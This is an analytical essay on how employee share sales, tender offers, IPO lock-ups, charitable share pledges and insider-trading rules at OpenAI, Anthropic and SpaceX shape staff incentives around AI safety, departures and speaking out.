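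Selling vested shares helps a company keep staff mainly by making their unvested shares more attractive. Employees already own their vested shares and could leave and still take part in a sale, since OpenAI has let former staff sell too. Suppose an employee has $4 million of unvested shares and values shares they can't sell at 60% of the official price. To them, the unvested shares are worth $2.4 million. If they come to trust that the company will hold a sale every year, that value rises to close to $4 million, which gives them nearly $1.6 million more to lose by leaving.

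OpenAI seems to have kept using sales this way even as it prepared to list. Wilson reports that it began planning another sale in June 2026, the same week it announced its draft IPO papers. Ken Smythe, who runs the investment firm Next Round Capital, called such sales "just a release valve" that doesn't remove the incentive to list. Wilson advises employers to let staff sell enough to stay content but not so much that they stop caring about future gains. But at a company trying to build dangerous technology carefully, it may be good for some staff to care less about those gains.

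### What happened when other companies listed

The best-known study of what happens when staff become able to sell their shares is *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015), which compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies might withdraw because their research is going badly, which could skew a simple comparison. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index while banks were collecting orders for the shares. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, but a few bad weeks on the Nasdaq shouldn't affect the quality of its research five years later.

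Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) put the number of companies at nearly 2,000. The main results were:

- The average quality of innovation, which Bernstein measured from patents, fell by about 40% over the five years after a listing, according to Dworin. At companies that withdrew, it stayed on the same path.
- Inventors were roughly 18% more likely to leave. If 10 out of 100 would have left anyway, about 12 left after a listing.
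- The quality of patents by inventors who stayed fell by almost 50%, according to VentureBeat.

An earlier draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), estimated a 50% decline in the novelty of innovation, so the estimated size of the decline depends on the version and the measure. The companies made up for part of the loss by hiring new people and buying other companies' inventions (Bernstein, *IPOs and Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012).

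These results are consistent with the idea that rich employees leave or try less hard. But a listing also brings new shareholders, public accounts and pressure to meet quarterly targets. VentureBeat reports that innovation held up better where the chief executive also chaired the board. Bernstein attributed this to those leaders being better able to resist market pressure. Employees at those companies could presumably sell their shares just as easily, so the ability to sell probably explains only part of the decline.

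Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie found that a successful IPO increased departures of highly paid employees to start-ups but didn't significantly affect earnings growth among people who had joined before the listing. The departures may have increased because people with money from their shares can more easily risk joining or founding a new company. For AI governance, these new companies could matter more than the loss of a few researchers, because a safety board can't supervise what former employees build elsewhere.

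Bernstein found that companies' innovation became more incremental and less ambitious after listing, but it's hard to say how much of this applies to OpenAI's sales. An employee who sells in a company-run offer gets cash, but the company doesn't gain thousands of new shareholders or a daily share price. The finding is also about innovation rather than safety, and some people who worry about AI would welcome the same change in its developers.

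### Why Anthropic's staff kept their shares

Share sales can't change the incentives of staff who don't want to sell. In early 2026, many Anthropic employees chose to keep their shares. The company's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April, according to SightsIn Plus.

The worked example shows roughly how optimistic such people had to be. Suppose the employee with $50 million of shares believes the price will either double or halve. With log utility, keeping everything is better than selling $30 million only if they think doubling is at least 56% likely. At those odds, the shares would gain about 35% on average. That's a high return to expect, but it wasn't unreasonable at Anthropic, whose shares had more than doubled by the end of May.

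SightsIn Plus concludes from the low sales that the people closest to the technology believed Anthropic's models would stay ahead. Many of them probably did, but some may have kept their shares to delay paying tax, and others because they planned to give them away. The low sales also don't show that staff cared more about the mission than about money, since someone who cared only about money would also have waited for a better price.

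Employees who kept their shares went into the listing with more at stake. Someone who had $20 million of shares in February and kept them all had about $48 million by the end of May. A 20% fall would then have cost them $9.6 million instead of $4 million.

### Who leaves after a sale

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how many people leave after a share sale, and individual departures are a poor substitute. If 10% of a company's 5,000 employees leave each year, about 80 will leave in any two months, with or without a sale. People also leave shortly before sales. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, left in July 2026, a month before its buyback (凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026).

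OpenAI could use its own eligibility rules to test whether selling shares makes staff more likely to leave. In the October 2025 sale, employees with 25 months of service could sell and those with 23 months couldn't, though the two groups would otherwise be much alike. If many more people in the first group left over the following year, the sale was probably the reason. There might be too few people near the cutoff for a clear answer, but this comparison would be much better evidence than looking at who resigned and when.

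Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 led to arguments about money. Jacob Coxon raised the subject himself, telling Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so selling Anthropic shares did not give him the money to leave. He also had equity in OpenAI, but it is unclear from the interview whether he ever sold any. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

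David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to adopt the slow planning and layers of backup found in nuclear power plants. He had spent three and a half years at the company (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Neither report mentions his finances.

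After Robinson's resignation, one reader proposed requiring anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out, 凤凰网 reports. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, joked that people speak freely about AI once they have made enough money from it. Others replied that people without money often can't risk telling the truth, and that having money doesn't make what someone says false. 凤凰网 doesn't say whether Robinson owned or had sold any shares, so we can't infer anything about the effect of selling from his resignation.

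Disclosing former employees' shareholdings would help people judge their warnings, and might make some warnings more credible than the critics expect. Someone who still owns shares and warns that the company is dangerous is speaking against their own financial interest. Someone who has sold everything gains or loses little from the share price, so they have less reason to mislead in either direction. Warnings from someone who now holds shares in a competitor call for the most caution. Suspicion of wealthy former employees is still a drawback of large share sales, because people may be less likely to believe them even if the money makes it easier for them to speak out.

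### Giving shares away

Staff can also reduce their own financial stake by giving shares to charity. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Employees had separately pledged shares "worth billions at current prices", and the company would match those donations, according to NDTV.

The value of the founders' pledge depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. Fortune (2026) reported that when the founders announced the pledge, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so 80% of the combined wealth of all seven was about $21 billion. Lichtenberg describes the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic equity, and each founder had about 240 million shares at the listing. At the IPO price of $83, the pledge was worth about $112 billion. It is apparently not legally binding, and nobody knows how quickly the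 founders will give the money away.

A charitable pledge reduces the personal wealth a founder has at stake in the share price, but they may still care about the price just as much. If the price falls 20% from the IPO level, each founder loses about $4 billion, of which $3.2 billion would have gone to charity. A founder who keeps about $4 billion may hardly notice losing the other $800 million. But Amodei's letter mentions global health programmes that have saved tens of millions of lives, and such programmes can usefully spend billions. A founder who cares about them may mind losing the $3.2 billion a great deal.

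The argument that rich people care less about extra money applies less well to donors. A person who believes that every few thousand dollars saves a life can always find a reason to want a higher share price, even after they have everything they want for themselves, and may find that reason easier to defend than greed. But a donor who mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI would defeat their own purpose by supporting a reckless launch to raise money for safety research.

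When a company matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, it gives them more reason to care about the share price. Under Anthropic's early terms, the company gave three shares for each one an employee pledged, up to half of the employee's stock grant. Someone with a $10 million grant could pledge $5 million, and the company would add $15 million, for a total of $20 million to charity. A 20% fall in the share price would then cost the employee $1 million and their charities $4 million. Without the pledge, the same fall would cost the employee $2 million and the charities nothing.

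American tax law also encourages donors to hold shares until they can give them away. Suppose an employee received shares long ago at almost no cost, and they are now worth $1 million. If the employee sells them and pays 20% in federal capital gains tax, $800,000 is left for charity. If the employee donates the shares directly, the charity receives the full $1 million, and the employee can usually claim a tax deduction. So an employee who plans to donate may turn down a chance to sell and stay fully exposed to changes in the share price.

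OpenAI's staff could donate equity only when the company opened a round for it. While they waited for the November 2025 round, the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $500 billion. The delay probably made the donations larger, but if the share price had fallen, the charities would have received less and the donors could not have prevented it.

Some recipients of donated shares could come to depend on the companies' success. Many people at AI companies want to support research on AI safety, and some of the groups that do this research also evaluate or criticise the companies. Suppose a safety group gets 60% of its $10 million budget from gifts of Anthropic shares. If gifts fall in line with the share price, a 20% drop costs the group $1.2 million, enough to employ several researchers. Its director would then have a reason to hesitate before publishing a report that might cause such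 a drop, even if no donor made a threat.

The worry that safety groups will soften their findings to protect the value of donated shares is reasonable, but so far it is mostly a prediction, with no well-documented case. Refusing money from AI staff may also be worse, since a group that does so may not have enough to do the research at all.

Charities can partly protect themselves by selling shares as soon as they receive them. They can do this with Anthropic's Class A shares now that those trade on Nasdaq. A charity that received OpenAI shares directly would need the company's consent to sell them, leaving it in much the same position as an employee. Even if a charity sells immediately, the value of the next gift it receives still depends on the share price. Donors could help by pledging fixed dollar amounts for several years, ideally through a fund that doesn't tell recipients which company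 the money came from.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund raises the same problem on a larger scale. Lichtenberg reports that the company gave the fund 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. If the fund pays for work on AI's effects on society, much of that work will depend on the financial success of a company whose effects it is meant to study.

### Whether sales make staff more cautious

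Sales could help safety because people with cash are freer to follow their conscience. The worked example supports this argument, since selling $30 million of shares cuts the personal cost of a delay by more than half. One former OpenAI employee sold all their equity specifically to avoid a conflict of interest, but someone who does that already cares about being impartial. Their example doesn't show that an employee with no particular interest in safety would develop one after a sale.

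Share sales could make a company less cautious if the staff most worried about safety leave afterwards. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers are especially worried about safety, and 10 of them leave after a sale because they can now afford to. If nobody else leaves, the proportion who are especially worried falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90). Selling may have made each seller freer to speak, but the company now has fewer people who want to. Those who left might do more good as critics or at other organisations, though they would no longer see what the company was doing.

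The opposing argument is that regular sales make staff more commercial, because they attract people who want to get rich quickly and give everyone a reason to follow the valuation. Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, according to Fore. His concern deserves some weight because he had little to gain from admitting it. But it is about how much the shares are worth, and sales are only part of that, since Anthropic's staff would have been rich on paper without them.

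Meta and Google compete with private AI companies for researchers and pay them in shares that they can sell on any trading day. A private AI company that never let its staff sell shares would probably have to offer them more equity or higher salaries, or lose them. More equity would increase their exposure to the share price, and researchers who left for Meta or Google would still work on AI, but at a company with no foundation or trust to oversee it.

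The two cases are compatible because employees should become more sensitive to the share price when they hope to sell soon and less sensitive once they have sold. A company could test this by comparing how often employees raise safety objections in the months before and after a sale, adjusting for the timing of model releases. If the theory is right, objections should become rarer as a sale approaches and more common afterwards, especially among people who sold a lot.

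New grants may matter more than either effect. Someone who sells $30 million of shares and then receives another $30 million has as many dollars exposed to the share price as before, and has to stay for the new shares to vest. If a company wants the people who review its models for safety to be independent of its share price, it could let them sell their existing shares and then pay them mostly in cash. It would probably have to offer them more money in total, since they would give up the chance of large gains.

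## How a stock-market listing replaces company-run sales

Employees of a listed company don't need the company to find a buyer, approve one or agree on a price, but they can't sell whenever they like. At first, lock-ups prevent staff from selling most of their shares. After that, the company usually decides in which weeks staff may trade, and insider-trading law bars anyone from trading while they know something important that the public doesn't.

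### What Anthropic's insiders could sell

Anthropic's founders were the only existing holders who sold at the offer price of $83. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares. Their combined sales account for all the sales by existing holders that Anthropic announced. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his holding.

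Other staff had to wait until trading began, and could then sell only part of their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first trading day. This was 10% of the group's locked-up shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). At $83 each, 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion, more than OpenAI's staff have received from all of its company-run sales.

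The rest become available in stages:

| Date | Who can sell | Amount released |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders | Up to 315 million shares |
| 15 December 2026 | Larger holders | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Larger holders | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Larger holders | Up to 353 million |
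| 2 February 2027 | Larger holders | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Employees and others | About 1.7 billion, including 35% of employees' locked-up shares |
| About mid-May 2027 | Founders | 29% of their shares |

The amounts come from MarketWatch, while the 35% figure for employees and the founders' date come from Novaknown, a less established source. The figures are consistent, since 35% of the staff group's shares would be about 1.1 billion of the 1.7 billion.

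Securities law can add a further wait. According to the sample prospectus text in Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, people who received shares under Rule 701, an exemption for employee pay, must wait 90 days after the prospectus before selling under that rule. Shares that a company registers on Form S-8, a short form for employee stock plans, can go on sale sooner. Two colleagues with the same number of shares may therefore be able to start selling on different dates, depending on how and when they got their shares.

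About 857 million shares were traded on the first day, but outsiders can't tell how many employees sold, because ordinary staff don't have to report their trades. Directors and senior officers do, and by 26 November none of Anthropic's had reported a sale on the market. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price.

### A price that changes every day

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $88.30 the next day and at $81.91 on 24 November. They fell as low as $73.85 that week but closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

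After a listing, colleagues who sell at different times can get very different prices, unlike in a tender offer. An employee who sold 10,000 shares at the first trade received $1.115 million, while a colleague who sold the same number at the close on 24 November received $819,100.

Novaknown criticises the founders for selling before the public could, at a price that excitement about the IPO had already raised. The founders did get certainty that nobody else had, but staff who sold in the first minutes got a much better price. Each founder would have made about $106 million more by selling at $114.44.

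### Knowing too much to sell

An employee who is aware of material non-public information about a listed company generally can't trade its shares until the information is public or is no longer material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. US courts judge whether a possible event is material by weighing both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

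Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a flaw in a model due for release. She thinks there is a 30% chance it will delay the model by several months, and that a delay would cut the share price by 15%. The expected loss is 4.5%, or about $69 billion of the company's market value at the price on the morning of 4 December. Courts don't use a fixed threshold for the size of the loss, but a reasonable investor would want to know about the flaw. The researcher probably can't legally sell her shares, and she can't tip off a friend.

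An unreleased capability can cause the same problem. If a colleague knows that a model in training can do something valuable that no released model can, he can't buy shares before the announcement. He can't safely sell them either, even though selling early would probably earn him less than waiting, because the ban covers both buying and selling.

At most companies, the people who regularly have information that could affect the share price work in finance, legal or senior management. At an AI company, a junior researcher or anyone who reads the right internal discussion may have it too. Most safety results are too routine to affect the price, but an employee may struggle to tell which ones aren't, and acting on a wrong guess could be a crime.

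This was easier to handle in company-run sales, where OpenAI could share the same confidential details with buyers and sellers. Nobody can share those details with an anonymous buyer on Nasdaq.

Insider-trading law could affect safety work. Staff who want to sell shares have a reason to favour publishing a safety finding quickly, because they can trade once it is public. But they also have a reason to avoid learning about it, and the company has a reason to tell fewer people, so that fewer are barred from trading. Having fewer informed staff would hurt a company that relies on them to notice problems.

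Someone who resigns over an unpublished finding may be in the worst position, because their confidentiality agreement may stop them from publishing it and insider-trading law may stop them from selling their shares until someone else publishes it. They can lawfully report the finding to a regulator, but that doesn't make it public.

### Trading windows and preset plans

Listed companies usually manage these risks with trading windows, which open for a few weeks shortly after each set of quarterly results, when investors have fresh information. The company can also close a window early if something important is happening. Windows work well for financial secrets, which companies disclose in their results, but less well for AI research, because quarterly accounts don't cover what the next model can do.

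The main alternative is a preset trading plan under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. An employee who has no inside information signs a written plan that fixes the number of shares to sell, the dates and, optionally, a minimum price. Sales under the plan are lawful even if the employee has since learned inside information, because the employee decided to sell before learning it.

For example, an employee might sign a plan in March to sell 1,000 shares a month from May to December. If she discovers a serious flaw in June, the July sale still goes ahead, and she can't increase it to 5,000 shares. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days between signing a plan and the first sale, and directors and officers must wait at least 90.

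In July 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company might put ordinary staff on stock trading plans. Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports* said that all employees might have to use the plans, to avoid insider-trading concerns, and that companies typically reserve them for top executives and some finance and legal staff. There is no public report that Anthropic adopted the idea. The first-day sales don't show whether it did, because an employee who had signed a plan by mid-October could have sold under it on 19 November.

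Compulsory plans would suit an AI company fairly well. The company wouldn't have to work out what each of 5,300 people knew on the day they sold. A critic whose sales followed a schedule could more easily show that they hadn't cashed out just before speaking up. Like more frequent tender offers, scheduled sales would make the timing of bad news matter less to staff.

The main weakness is that employees can't rely on a plan if they had inside information when they signed it, and a researcher who works on the next model may nearly always have some. A longer wait before the first sale would help, because after six months most of what the researcher knew at signing would probably be public or out of date. But staff would lose flexibility, and someone who needed money for a house might have to plan half a year ahead.

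### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, initially gave its insiders less access to cash. None of its existing shareholders sold in its June IPO, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Its first lock-up release, in August, more than doubled the number of publicly traded shares, and another 12.9 billion are due for release by mid-2027. It is unclear how many of the shares released in August belonged to employees, or how many of those employees work on AI.

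SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in the IPO, and they had fallen to $118.24 by 23 July, as The Information reported. Anyone who had to wait until August to sell missed the higher prices of the first weeks and may have received less for their shares.

xAI's staff also have different incentives from Anthropic's. SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellite internet as well as AI, so a delay to an xAI model should affect SpaceX's share price less than a similar delay at Anthropic would affect Anthropic's. xAI's researchers therefore have less to lose from caution, at least through their shares.

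OpenAI's staff still depend on company-run sales, and they may need at least one more because a listing is not expected before 2027. They are also partly shielded from bad news. On 4 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. The report helped turn a 15% gain in SoftBank's shares into a 7% loss in a single day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Because OpenAI's shares have no public price, its employees will learn whether the news lowered the value of their shares when the company next negotiates a sale.

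### The leverage that listing removes

For staff who might criticise the company, the biggest change after a listing is that it can't stop them from selling their shares. OpenAI once threatened to exclude people from its tender offers, but former Anthropic employees can sell through any broker once their lock-up ends, whatever they have said about the company. Anthropic also loses the power to choose who buys its shares, so it has to rely on its share classes to keep outsiders from taking control.

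After a listing, the company still has some leverage over its employees. It can dismiss them before their shares vest. Companies also often require certain staff to get approval before each trade, and a lawyer who refuses may be unable to give the reason without revealing inside information, so an employee who suspects that the refusal is a punishment might have no way to check. Lock-up agreements also commonly let the banks that ran the IPO release individual holders early, which could favour people on good terms with management.

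A listed company has weaker powers over employees' share sales than a private company does. Its approval rules delay a sale by weeks or months, whereas a private company can exclude someone from tender offers for years. The listed company's powers also matter much less after an employee leaves, when criticism is most likely.

### The pressure that a daily price adds

A public price shows employees every day what investors think of the company. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, so someone who started the day with $10 million of stock gained about $1.6 million. A private company's valuation may stay the same for months, and few people can tell how a particular decision affected it.

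Large swings in the share price can hide the effect of a safety decision. If delaying a model lowers the price by 3% on a day when AI stocks fall by 8%, employees may never know what the delay cost them. Anthropic's early price moves often followed the wider market, so staff who watch the price closely may learn more about investors' mood than about their own company.

Quarterly results probably add more pressure than daily prices do. Some investors were already concerned about Anthropic's growth when it listed. Its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, down from 144% the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Delaying a launch from late March to mid-April would hardly matter to an investor who plans to hold for ten years, but it could make the company miss analysts' forecasts for the first quarter, so managers would have a reason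 to cut short the last few weeks of testing.

However, listing also gives directors a financial reason to disclose major safety failures, though not necessarily to prevent them. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them about a serious problem if the share price falls when the truth comes out. The risk of these lawsuits may also make lawyers more careful about what staff write down.

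MarketWatch expected the lock-up releases to push the price down by greatly increasing the supply of shares. But buyers know the release dates in advance, so the price should already reflect much of that increase. The price rose by about 30% in the two weeks after the article appeared, though the largest releases are still to come.

The release of locked-up shares after the annual results could briefly give staff the same reason as a tender offer to want bad news delayed. At the price on the morning of 4 December, 35% of the staff group's locked-up shares would be worth about $126 billion, and employees will be able to start selling them on the same day.
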